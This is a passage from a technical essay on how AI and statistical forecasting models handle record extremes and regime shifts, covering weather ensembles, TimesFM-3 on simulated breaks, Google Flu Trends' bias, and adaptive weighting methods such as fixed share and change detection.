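|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
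| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The raw physics ensemble gave no warning of about two in five records. In London, 36 hours before the heatwave peaked on 19 July 2022, every member of the physics ensemble forecast a temperature below the one that occurred, while WeatherGen gave substantial probability to values close to it. This is the opposite of what Engelke's argument would lead us to expect. The physics model's equations allowed for record heat, but its forecasts were too cool and too similar to one another.

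The corrected physics ensemble missed about as few records as WeatherNext 2, but it forecast about 39% more records than occurred. The share of missed records counts only days on which a record fell, so a model can improve its score by exaggerating, as it can when errors are measured only on selected days. The Brier score also counts false alarms, and by that measure the correction achieved a little over half of WeatherNext 2's improvement. Much of the physics ensemble's weakness was therefore a known kind of fault that forecasters could reduce using two years of past forecasts, but WeatherNext 2 still had the better Brier score after the correction.

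The verdict also depends on what the researchers treat as the truth. No thermometer network covers the whole world, so they compare forecasts with maps that combine observations with a physics model. Two such maps are ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and the European centre's operational analysis, the starting point for its forecasts. In 2022 ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

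The forecasts in the table were scored against the operational analysis, on which the developers had fine-tuned both AI models. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles forecast daytime records better than the physics ensemble but had worse Brier scores for records at midnight Greenwich time, which is night over most land. An earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat the physics ensemble in 2020 when scored against ERA5 but did worst of all against the operational analysis.

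Readings from 5,778 weather stations are a more independent check, though both maps also use them. The AI advantage also held on this test. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% half a day later. But the raw forecasts from both AI ensembles still gave no warning of 50–52% of the station records, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

### How far beyond the record

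Barely breaking a record is a mild change of conditions. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested larger changes by raising the threshold in steps beyond the 1979–2021 record. One unit is the standard deviation of the yearly highs (or lows) for that place and month, so two units beyond the record is very unusual. They compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble for 2022, using a proper score that measures errors in the forecast probabilities of every value beyond the threshold. The score includes all days, so it also penalises false alarms. The table shows the range of improvement over the physics ensemble, with ERA5 as the truth.

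| Forecast | Threshold at the record | Threshold two units beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, two days ahead | 18–34% | 55–62% |
| Heat, ten days ahead | 2–10% | 26–46% |
| Cold, two days ahead | 34–41% | 20–42% |

If AI models could not extrapolate, their advantage should shrink as the threshold rises. For heat it grew. But the reason is less encouraging than the numbers, because the physics ensemble forecast heat two units beyond the record about eight times as often as it happened. The AI models scored well largely by avoiding those false alarms. Only 28 such cases occurred, many of them possibly from the same few heatwaves, and on those 28 WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. (This comparison selects on extreme outcomes, so it favours the ensemble that predicted extreme heat too often.)

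The results for cold are stronger evidence of skill at extrapolation. In the 203 cases at least two units below the record, WeatherNext 2's average error score was about half the physics ensemble's, 0.379 against 0.737. Its advantage there came from better forecasts of the events themselves.

Wind was harder for the AI models. Two days ahead, at the record threshold, three of the four beat the physics ensemble by 16% to 19%, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, did 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two units beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and another model had fallen about 5% behind the ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat the ensemble at every threshold and lead time.

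Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that the results depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. They took the record values from ERA5, on which all four AI models had trained. The physics ensemble has a slightly different climate, which may explain some of its false alarms. When they used the operational analysis as the truth instead, three of the four AI models generally did worse than the physics ensemble at forecasting heat at the record threshold, but most did better than it again as the threshold rose.

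They then repeated the original comparison of deterministic models for 2020. On record heat and cold, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when measured against the operational analysis. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds up better for wind than for temperature, though selection distorts errors measured on observed records.

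The replies weaken the claim that AI models fail first, but they don't establish the opposite. Both rely mainly on data from 2022. One covers only temperature and the other adds wind, so neither tests record rainfall. An event that sets a local record may also resemble events elsewhere in a model's global training data. To test whether a model can forecast something new to it, researchers would have to remove similar events from the training data and retrain the model, as Wessel and colleagues recommend. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic AI models too.

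### Cyclones and other hazards

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on tropical cyclones from 2025. For about 90% of 41 storms, FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the physics ensemble did. It was also better at locating the strongest winds within a storm. Its advantage over the physics ensemble was larger around cyclones than across the globe, which is evidence against the idea that AI models do well only on ordinary weather.

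But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds, and the physics ensemble was more accurate. The training data may be the cause. ERA5 understates cyclone winds, and the AI models' winds stayed close to ERA5's even after their developers fine-tuned them on the operational analysis, which has stronger winds. If so, the models reproduced a fault in their training data rather than failing because conditions had changed, and adding ordinary storms of the same kind to that data would not have corrected it.

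Unusual storms aren't always harder for an opaque model. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorted 104 Pacific storms by the shape of their paths. Pangu-Weather's position errors were 13.5% smaller than those of the European physics model on the 83 ordinary storms and 9.4% larger on the 14 that turned suddenly. On the seven that looped, which were rarer still, its errors were 33% smaller. The researchers suggest that Pangu-Weather predicts large wind patterns well but not the structure of the storm's core, which matters more when the surrounding winds are weak. That would explain its larger errors on sudden turns better than rarity does. But with groups this small, a few storms could change the result, and Pangu-Weather is an older, deterministic model.

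The most varied test is *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026), which uses events from 2020 to 2024. It covers only deterministic models, so the objections to Zhang and colleagues' comparison partly apply to it. To reduce the forecaster's dilemma, it also includes marginal events, days that were nearly extreme, for three of the five hazards.

| Hazard | How the AI models compared with HRES |
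|---|---|
| Heatwaves | Better on marginal days; on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, one AI model was better on the highs at every range and none on the lows |
| Severe freezes | Struggled with the lowest temperatures at longer ranges |
| Outbreaks of severe storms | Better at locating the area at risk, but predicted too much risk on marginal days |
| Atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) | Better overlap with the actual area in almost all cases |
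| Cyclones at landfall | Mostly better on pressure in the Western Hemisphere, worse on wind speed in the Eastern |

The results for severe storms show why marginal events matter. Testing the AI models only on outbreak days would have made them look better than they were, because a model that exaggerates the risk does well when storms do break out.

### Breaks and plateaus in simulated data

Record-breaking values test whether a model can handle a more extreme result of the same process. A regime shift changes the process itself, and real data seldom contain enough shifts for a fair comparison. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) therefore simulated their own in *Foundation or Formula?*. They generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, so no pretrained model could have seen the data. Each series had 24, 48, 96 or 200 past values, and the models had to forecast the next 12.

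The opaque model was TimesFM-3, a neural network with 330 million parameters that Google released in August 2026. The researchers compared it with standard statistical methods on automatic settings. Before producing any forecasts, they fixed the data-generating processes, the methods and five predictions. They predicted that a statistical method would win wherever its own family of models had generated the data, and that TimesFM-3 would win where none of the families had. The first prediction was wrong and the second was only partly correct.

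For each process and length, the researchers compared every method's average error with that of the best method. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times the best method's, while the error reached 2.22 times for automatic ARIMA, 3.00 times for an average of three statistical methods and 3.50 times for exponential smoothing. The researchers chose this summary after seeing the forecasts, so it is weaker evidence than a planned result.

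These failures show how a baseline's assumptions can be wrong. The largest failures for ARIMA and exponential smoothing came from monthly series with only two years of data. Both methods can represent a seasonal pattern, but their automatic procedures almost always left it out because two years were too few to fit one. Even on data generated by an exponential-smoothing process, exponential smoothing had 2.7 times the error of repeating last year's values.

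Another statistical method, Theta, assumes a fixed seasonal pattern. On a process whose pattern drifted, Theta's error rose from 1.94 with 48 past values to 4.16 with 200, because the longer history contained more of the outdated pattern. TimesFM-3's error was 1.16 with 200 values, but automatic ARIMA, which allows the pattern to drift, had an error of 0.89. A forecaster who knew about the drift could therefore have chosen a baseline that was more accurate than the opaque model.

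Part of TimesFM-3's advantage in the worst case depends on which methods it is compared with. In a later version with varied settings, the statistical methods had to test for a seasonal pattern instead of being given it, and the worst ratios became almost equal, at 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for ARIMA. ARIMA's forecasts in its worst case were no better than before, but they were now compared with a weaker alternative, because the rule of repeating last year's values was no longer set up for seasonal data.

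Two of the nine processes involve a change that no statistical method in the test represents. In the first, the level of the series jumps 70% of the way through the history, by ten times the standard deviation of the noise. In the second, growth slows and levels off, as it does for a product that most customers have already bought. The table shows average errors, divided by the typical change from one value to the next in the history.

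| Process and past values | TimesFM-3 | Automatic ARIMA | Exponential smoothing | Repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, 24 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Jump, 48 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Jump, 96 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| Jump, 200 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Levelling off, 24 | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 5.42 |
| Levelling off, 48 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.60 | 4.24 |
| Levelling off, 96 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 1.66 |
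| Levelling off, 200 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

After a jump, the methods were about equally accurate, with TimesFM-3 ahead only at the two middle lengths, but TimesFM-3 estimated its uncertainty better. Ranges meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained 97% or more with the statistical methods, which treated the jump as a sign that the series was very noisy. TimesFM-3's ranges were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89%. The test measures only how well the methods recover from a jump already in the history, since none could have predicted the jump beforehand.

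When growth levelled off, TimesFM-3 clearly beat ARIMA and exponential smoothing if the models had 48 or 96 past values, though Theta beat it with 96. It failed badly over a longer horizon, when the models had to forecast 48 values ahead on newly generated series. With 200 past values, the series had already flattened at about 200 and stayed there, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last step. Two other pretrained models also forecast a decline. TimesFM-3's error was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value. Nobody knows why the pretrained models predicted a fall, but limiting how far the forecast could move from the last value would have prevented most of the error.

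Even without this process, ARIMA had a better worst case than TimesFM-3 at steps 25 to 48 (a ratio of 1.41 against 1.80). TimesFM-3's robustness also doesn't extend to opaque models in general. Four other pretrained models had worst ratios between 2.18 and 3.06 at the original 12 steps, no better as a group than ARIMA. One of them was TimesFM-2.5, the previous version, so a forecaster could not have inferred the new version's robustness from the old one's record.

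Real data gave a less dramatic result. On 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented training data ended, its average error was 0.607 and ARIMA's was 0.540. This difference could be due to chance. A few large misses raised TimesFM-3's average. For example, after the interest-rate cuts of 2024, it forecast that short-term rates would keep moving much further than they did.

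### Which changes favour which model

The evidence doesn't support lowering w for every kind of unfamiliar condition. For record heat and cold, the best AI ensembles were usually more accurate than the physics ensemble, so a forecaster who switched to the physics model whenever a record looked possible would probably do worse. Forecasters have good reason to give the physics model more weight for the strongest winds in a cyclone, because the AI models' winds are too weak even in storms that break no records. None of the weather studies tested a blend of AI and physics ensembles on records, so they don't establish what w should be.

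A statistical baseline fails when a change violates one of its assumptions. For example, a fixed seasonal pattern fails when the seasons drift, and a straight trend fails when growth slows. People who understand the baseline can anticipate these failures and choose another baseline or raise w. They couldn't have anticipated TimesFM-3's false decline, which someone had to discover by testing the model.

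All these rankings depend on how error is measured, and sometimes that choice alone decides which model wins. One of Ebrahim and colleagues' processes imitated a spare part that nobody orders in about 70% of periods. TimesFM-3's absolute error was 22% to 27% lower than that of the best general-purpose statistical method, but its squared error was higher at every length. Absolute error is lowest on average when the forecast is the median, which here is zero or close to it, and always forecasting zero had a lower absolute error than any model. A warehouse that followed such a forecast would keep running out of stock. Forecasting the average demand, which minimizes squared error, is closer to what the warehouse needs.

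The right score for forecasts of record heat depends on how people use them. Suppose an alert costs a city 1 and avoids a loss of 20 if a record falls. The city should issue an alert whenever the chance of a record is above 5%. It therefore needs to know how often records fall when the forecast probability is around 5%, which it can only learn from a test that includes days without records. The average temperature forecast and the error on days when records fell are nearly irrelevant to this decision.

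## How weights go wrong after a regime shift, and how fast they recover

A forecaster who can't predict which model a regime shift will hurt usually still uses a stale weight the day after, meaning one fitted before the shift. Suppose the opaque model in the running example starts forecasting 3 too high and nothing else changes. Its squared error rises from 1 to 1 + 3² = 10. With a weight of w = 0.8 on the opaque model, the blend has a bias of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which adds 2.4² = 5.76 to its squared error.

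| Forecast | Squared error before the shift | Squared error after it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model alone | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Stale weight, w = 0.8 | 0.80 | 6.56 |
| Baseline alone | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Equal split, w = 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.50 |
| Best new weight, w = 0.29 | 2.12 | 2.86 |
| w = 0.8, with the bias subtracted | – | 0.80 |

The stale blend is now worse than the baseline alone, though it would still be better if the bias were below about 2.2. Hendry and Clements (2004), in *Pooling of forecasts*, argue that plain averages may beat estimated weights when the level of a series shifts. Here an equal split is 0.45 worse than the old weights before the shift and 3.06 better after it. If nobody updates the weights, the equal split does better overall when the opaque model is biased more than about 13% of the time.

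The forecaster can correct for the opaque model's bias without knowing its exact size, by subtracting the model's latest error from its next forecast. This removes the bias, whereas lowering the model's weight only reduces its effect. The corrected forecast has a squared error of 2, because the noise in the latest error adds to the noise in the new one. Blending it with the baseline at w = 2/3 lowers the squared error to 1.33, less than half of what the best new weight gives without the correction. But if no shift has happened, there is no bias to remove, and subtracting the latest error doubles the opaque model's squared error.

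### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known opaque model to develop a bias like this. It estimated the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness from Google searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figures one or two weeks late, but Google could estimate the current week's figure.

Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points and kept the 45 that worked best together. With so many candidates, some terms were bound to match by coincidence, or because people search for them in winter. The engineers removed some of these by hand, including terms about high-school basketball. On 2007–08 data held out from training, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022)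 points out that correlation ignores a constant bias, so predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

In 2009 the model missed the outbreak of swine flu, which began outside the usual season. Google then rebuilt the model with about 160 search terms. From August 2011 to September 2013 the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point in the 2012–13 season its estimate was more than twice the official figure.

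Changes to Google's search engine are a likely cause of the overestimates. In June 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses for searches about symptoms. Both changes could have increased searches for flu treatments without any increase in flu, and those searches closely tracked the model's errors. Alarming press coverage may have contributed in the worst season, but it can't explain two years of overestimates. Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so outsiders can't confirm the cause.

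Forecasters could have corrected much of the error anyway, because one week's error helped predict the next. The table gives mean absolute errors, in percentage points of doctor visits, for weeks not used in fitting.

| Estimate | Error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older official figures, adjusted for the season | 0.311 |
| Both combined, with Google's latest known errors | 0.232 |

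Even three-week-old official figures estimated the current week more accurately than Google's model did. But adding Google's estimates to the official figures cut the error by a further quarter, so the searches still contained useful information while the model was badly biased. A forecaster who dropped the model would have lost that information. Some of the gain came from correcting the bias, since the combination also used the model's recent errors.

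Google revised the model in 2013 and 2014 and shut it down in 2015. Katsikopoulos and colleagues then compared it over its whole history with a rule that repeats the latest official weekly figure. The rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points and Google's was 0.38. This comparison slightly favors the rule, because the CDC revises its figures and the comparison used the final ones. With the figures as first published, where available, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google's model.

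### Why the latest value recovers quickly

Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit the rule's success to its simplicity. The economist Jennifer Castle argues instead, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (2021), that the rule did well because it adapts. Always predicting the long-run average is even simpler, but it stays wrong after a lasting change in the average. A regression on the latest official figure, refitted every week, did about as well as the rule in the flu comparison, which supports Castle's explanation.

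Economists call a lasting jump in a series' average a "location shift". Suppose a series varies randomly around 100 with a standard deviation of 1, then its average jumps to 110. A model fitted to the old data keeps predicting 100, while the simple rule predicts the most recent value.

| Period | Squared error, fitted model | Squared error, latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 1 | 2 |
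| At the jump | 101 | 102 |
| One period later | 101 | 2 |
| Every later period | 101 | 2 |

Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, explain that the latest value reflects everything that drives the series, including unidentified causes and unnoticed changes, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate any of them. But using the latest value as the forecast adds noise, which doubles the squared error in normal times. These forecasts also take longer to catch up when the change is gradual.

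Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) show in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that after a location shift, which is a change in the average of the process, even a perfect model of the old process gives biased forecasts until someone updates its estimate of the average. If every other coefficient changes but the average doesn't, the forecasts become noisier but not biased. Forecasters should therefore look first for errors that keep the same sign.

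A forecast that repeats the latest value always lags a trend. If cases in an epidemic grow by 10% a day, the forecast is about 9% too low every day. Clements and Hendry suggest using the fitted model to predict the change from the latest value. Subtracting an opaque model's latest error from its next forecast has a similar effect, and the forecaster can do it without knowing how the model works.

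### When both models fail

Moving weight to the baseline helps only if the baseline still works. Suppose that when the opaque model acquires its bias of 3, the baseline's typical error also doubles, from 2 to 4. Setting w to 0 in response to the shift would then give a squared error of 16, while keeping the stale weight of 0.8 would give 7.04. The best weight is 0.62, which gives 6.15.

The 2009 swine flu outbreak caused a simple baseline and an opaque model to fail at the same time. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tested a rule that repeats the figure for the same week of the previous year. The rule missed the outbreak, and its average error over the whole period was 0.73 percentage points, almost twice that of Google's model. Google's model failed for much the same reason, since it was trained on data from years in which flu peaked in winter. A forecaster who checked Google's estimates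 that summer against the previous year's figures would probably have found that they agreed.

A change can also give both models the same bias. If both predict 3 too high, their squared errors are 10 and 13, and the blend at w = 0.8 has a squared error of 9.8. The best weight is still 0.8, but the blend's error is now 2% lower than the opaque model's instead of 20% lower. Over a record in which such shared biases come and go, the models' errors would be strongly correlated.

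Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, found this problem in forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones. Grid operators publish a provisional demand figure quickly and a settled one months later. The researchers combined the operators' own forecasts with two correction methods. When the corrections were trained on provisional figures, all the candidate forecasts shared a bias relative to the settled figures, and the blend improved on the operators' forecasts in only four zones. When the corrections were trained on settled figures, the blend improved on the operators' forecasts in all seven zones, even with a simulated thirty-day delay, so the accuracy of the feedback mattered more here than its speed.

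### Gates that depend on old inputs

A gate sets the weight from the inputs, so it fails if the inputs stop indicating which model is better. Suppose a gate sends the 90% of cases that look familiar to the opaque model, which has a mean squared error of 1 on them, and the other 10% to the baseline, which has a mean squared error of 4. The overall error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. If the opaque model then develops a bias of 3 while the inputs look the same as before, the gate keeps sending it the same cases. The bias adds 3² = 9 to the opaque model's error, so the overall error rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

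A gate can also make the opposite mistake. A lender may start to receive applications from a new region where the opaque model works well. A gate that treats them as unfamiliar would send them to the baseline, giving a squared error of 4 instead of 1.

Google Flu Trends shows how such a gate could fail, although it didn't have one. A sharp rise in searches for flu treatments looks much the same whether the cause is a severe flu season or a new feature of the search engine. A gate that checked only whether search volumes were within their usual range might have let the inflated estimates through.

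To find information that a gate could use, Kim and colleagues tried to predict a fixed forecasting model's errors from summaries of its recent inputs. On all five standard datasets they tested, these predictions were worse than always predicting the average error. The model's errors were related to its previous errors on every dataset, though strongly on only one. The study covers only one forecasting model and one set of summaries, but it suggests adjusting the weights according to recent errors instead of recent inputs.

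### Windows and discounting

The simplest way to do this is to use only the last W forecasts, a rolling window, and set

w = (baseline's average squared error) / (sum of the two models' average squared errors)

This is Bates and Granger's weight for unrelated errors. In the running example, the opaque model's weight starts at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. After k forecasts with the bias, its average squared error over a window of W forecasts is typically 1 + 9k/W. This exceeds the baseline's 4 once k is more than a third of W, so the baseline regains the larger weight after 7 forecasts with a window of 20 and after 34 with a window of 100.

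Discounting makes old errors fade gradually instead of dropping them all at once. Each time a new error arrives, the forecaster multiplies the influence of every past error by a number slightly below 1. The table compares windows with discount factors that make the weight equally noisy. The last column shows the total expected squared error beyond that of the best new weight, excluding the effect of noise.

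| Method | Forecasts until the baseline has the larger weight | Typical error in w, stable conditions | Extra squared error per forecast, stable conditions | Total extra squared error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 20 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.026 | 16 |
| Discount factor 0.905 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.026 | 11 |
| Window of 100 | 34 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 70 |
| Discount factor 0.980 | 21 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 46 |

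The shorter window makes the weight about twice as noisy, but it does better overall if shifts like this one happen more than about once in 2,700 forecasts. The noise does little harm because the forecaster estimates only the size of each model's errors, and a slightly wrong weight adds little to the forecast error.

A short window can lead to very large errors when there are more models and more complex formulas. Qian and colleagues simulated series of 150 values whose dynamics changed after the 50th and 100th, and combined six simple models in several ways. The table gives errors relative to equal weights, which score 1.

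| Record used for the weights | Weights from each model's accuracy | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|
| All past forecasts | 1.005 | 1.026 |
| Last 40 | 0.992 | 1.060 |
| Last 20 | 0.980 | 1.64 |

Shortening the record helped the weights that depended only on each model's accuracy. The regression also used the correlations between the six models' errors, and with only 20 cases it mostly fitted noise. The figure of 1.64 is imprecise (standard error 0.42), but its direction matches theory. A forecaster who expects shifts should therefore combine a short record with a simple formula, or shrink the fitted weights.

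### The fixed-share algorithm

Some methods multiply a model's weight after every forecast by a factor that depends on how well it did. These methods adapt slowly if they never discount old results. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) makes this criticism of Bayesian model averaging, whose weights accumulate evidence over the whole record. In the running example, the opaque model beats the baseline by 3 per forecast before the shift and loses by 6 after it. If the shift comes after 200 forecasts, the baseline needs another 100 to catch up.

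*Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) reports a case from Chamonix, in the French Alps. The candidates included forecasts that were deliberately too warm or too cold, because these can be right in unusual weather. Their weights soon became negligible. In mid-December, two of them were briefly the only good forecasts available, but the algorithms needed far too many rounds to restore their weight. The sequel, *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025), notes that a sliding window reacts faster but lowers average performance.

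*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) solves the problem by preventing any weight from getting too small. For two models, its fixed-share algorithm has two steps after each forecast.

1. Multiply each model's weight by exp(−loss), then rescale the weights to sum to one. Call the opaque model's new weight v.
2. Make each model give a fraction α of its weight to the other, so that w = (1 − α)v + α(1 − v).

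The second step keeps w between α and 1 − α, so a model that has done badly for years needs only a few good forecasts to regain its influence. Such a model never regains its influence in the controller whose weights can only fall.

The guarantee compares the algorithm with someone who knew in hindsight which model to follow in each stretch of the record. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. Over T forecasts with m stretches, the total loss from combining two models exceeds that person's by at most

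ln 2 + (m − 1) ln(1/α) + (T − m) ln(1/(1 − α))

The second term is the extra loss from each switch, and the third is the extra loss from sharing weight when no switch is needed. A larger α reduces the extra loss from switches but increases it in stable periods. In the table, each model's loss is a tenth of its squared error, which is equivalent to the logarithmic loss if both models predict normal distributions with a variance of 5. The table assumes that losses equal their averages.

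| α | Forecasts until the baseline has the larger weight | Guaranteed limit on extra loss, 1,000 forecasts with one switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 15.3 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 108.1 |

Setting α close to the expected number of switches divided by the number of forecasts gives the best guarantee. *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) extended the guarantee to every stretch of the record, including one that begins just after a shift. It also proved that no algorithm has better worst-case guarantees on all stretches at once, though an algorithm can still do better on data other than the worst case.

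Fixed share is designed to follow the better model rather than find the best blend. With α = 0.01, w settles at about 0.96 before the shift and 0.02 after it. The squared errors are 0.93 and 3.83, whereas the best blends would give 0.80 and 2.86. A forecaster can narrow these gaps by adding a few fixed blends, such as w = 0.3 and w = 0.8, as candidates.

### Detecting the change

A forecaster can also keep the weight fixed until something signals a shift. The simplest alarm goes off when one of the opaque model's errors exceeds a threshold. If errors are normally distributed, the average waiting times in the running example are as follows.

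| Threshold | Forecasts between false alarms | Forecasts to detect a bias of 3 | Forecasts to detect a bias of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 3 | 370 | 2 | 44 |
| 4 | 15,800 | 6.3 | 740 |

A low threshold detects the shift almost immediately but produces a false alarm every 22 forecasts. If the forecaster responds to a false alarm by cutting w to 0.29, the squared error rises from 0.80 to 2.12 until someone restores the weight.

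Combining several errors makes small shifts easier to detect. If the forecaster averages the errors in blocks of nine and raises the alarm when an average is above 1 or below -1, a bias of 1 takes about 18 forecasts to detect instead of 44, and false alarms come once in about 3,300 forecasts instead of 370. But a bias of 3 takes nine forecasts to detect instead of two, so it makes sense to run both alarms. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a more efficient version that keeps a running total of errors and resets it to zero whenever it turns negative.

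Google's overestimates would have been easy to detect this way. If its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, at least 12 of those weeks must have come in a row. Twelve consecutive errors on the same side would happen by chance once in 2,048 times if each week were independent. Errors in flu estimates persist from week to week, so such a run is more likely than that, but anyone who kept count would have had good reason to subtract the bias.

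### Tests of adaptive weights

Recent tests suggest that adaptive weights are more useful for protecting against a bad model than for producing large gains. Kim and colleagues took a forecasting model that users can't retrain and blended it with two corrections, one fitted once and one updated continually. Over 28 pairs of datasets and models, the blend ranged from 0.15% less accurate than the original model to 11.5% more accurate. In the European demand forecasts, relying on a single correction raised the squared error by up to 102% in the zone where the operator's forecast was already very good. The researchers used failed experiments to work out when their method works, so these results describe cases that suit it.

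A shift can also favour the opaque model. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, forecast British inflation up to 24 months ahead. The trusted baseline was a standard statistical model that uses only past inflation. One of the opaque models used boosted trees to find patterns in tens of thousands of individual shop prices a month. The baseline was better at every forecast horizon before 2020. After 2020 the price model was better at nearly all of them, so switching to the baseline in response to the inflation shock would have been a mistake.

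The researchers combined these two forecasts with a third, based on economic indicators, using a version of fixed share. The blend was about as accurate as the baseline before 2020 and more accurate at all 24 forecast ranges afterwards. The weight on the price model peaked in 2023, after inflation had peaked in late 2022. Some delay was unavoidable, because nobody can score a two-year forecast until two years have passed.

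In other tests, updating the weights mattered little. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) used fixed share to combine forecasts of how many hard drives of each type would fail. On quarterly data, the blend beat the best single forecaster by 394 to 420 units of logarithmic score at every sharing rate above a very low minimum. Those rates include the extreme one that keeps the weights equal, so nearly all of the gain came from combining the forecasts, and updating the weights could have changed the result by at most 26 units.

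*Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution* (2026) similarly finds that, from 2008 to 2025, weights that followed recent performance did only slightly better than fixed ones. One month ahead, the adaptive blend's errors in forecasting the risk of unusually low prices were 1% to 13% smaller than a standard model's, depending on which economic indicator the blend used. For typical and unusually high prices, the errors were almost the same.

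Since fixed weights often do nearly as well, part of the protection must come from the mix of models. Wang and colleagues note that combining models helps after a structural break if they adapt at different speeds. An accurate opaque model that adapts slowly and a baseline that tracks the latest value are a better pair in this respect than two models fitted to the same long record.

### The first large loss

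Every method that learns from errors uses the old weight for the first forecast after a shift. If the opaque model in the running example is suddenly 100 too high, the blend at w = 0.8 is 80 too high and has a squared error of about 6,400, whatever the window, discount factor or sharing rate. Clements and Hendry find that even the latest-value rule does no better than a fitted model when the jump comes after the forecast.

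Delayed outcomes leave the forecaster unprotected for longer. If each outcome takes 24 periods to arrive, the forecaster makes about 24 forecasts at the stale weight before seeing any evidence of the shift. With a bias of 3, the total squared error of those forecasts is about 89 higher than it would be at the best new weight.

Fixed share limits the first loss after the shift when the forecasts are probabilities. With α = 0.01, the baseline always keeps at least 1% of the weight, so if it gives an event a 20% chance, the blend gives it at least 0.2%, even if the opaque model gives it no chance. That is still a very bad forecast if the event happens. When the forecast is a quantity, a 1% weight on the baseline doesn't limit the loss. A forecaster who could not survive one very large error has to restrict the opaque model before the shift, for example by capping how far it can move the forecast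 from the baseline.
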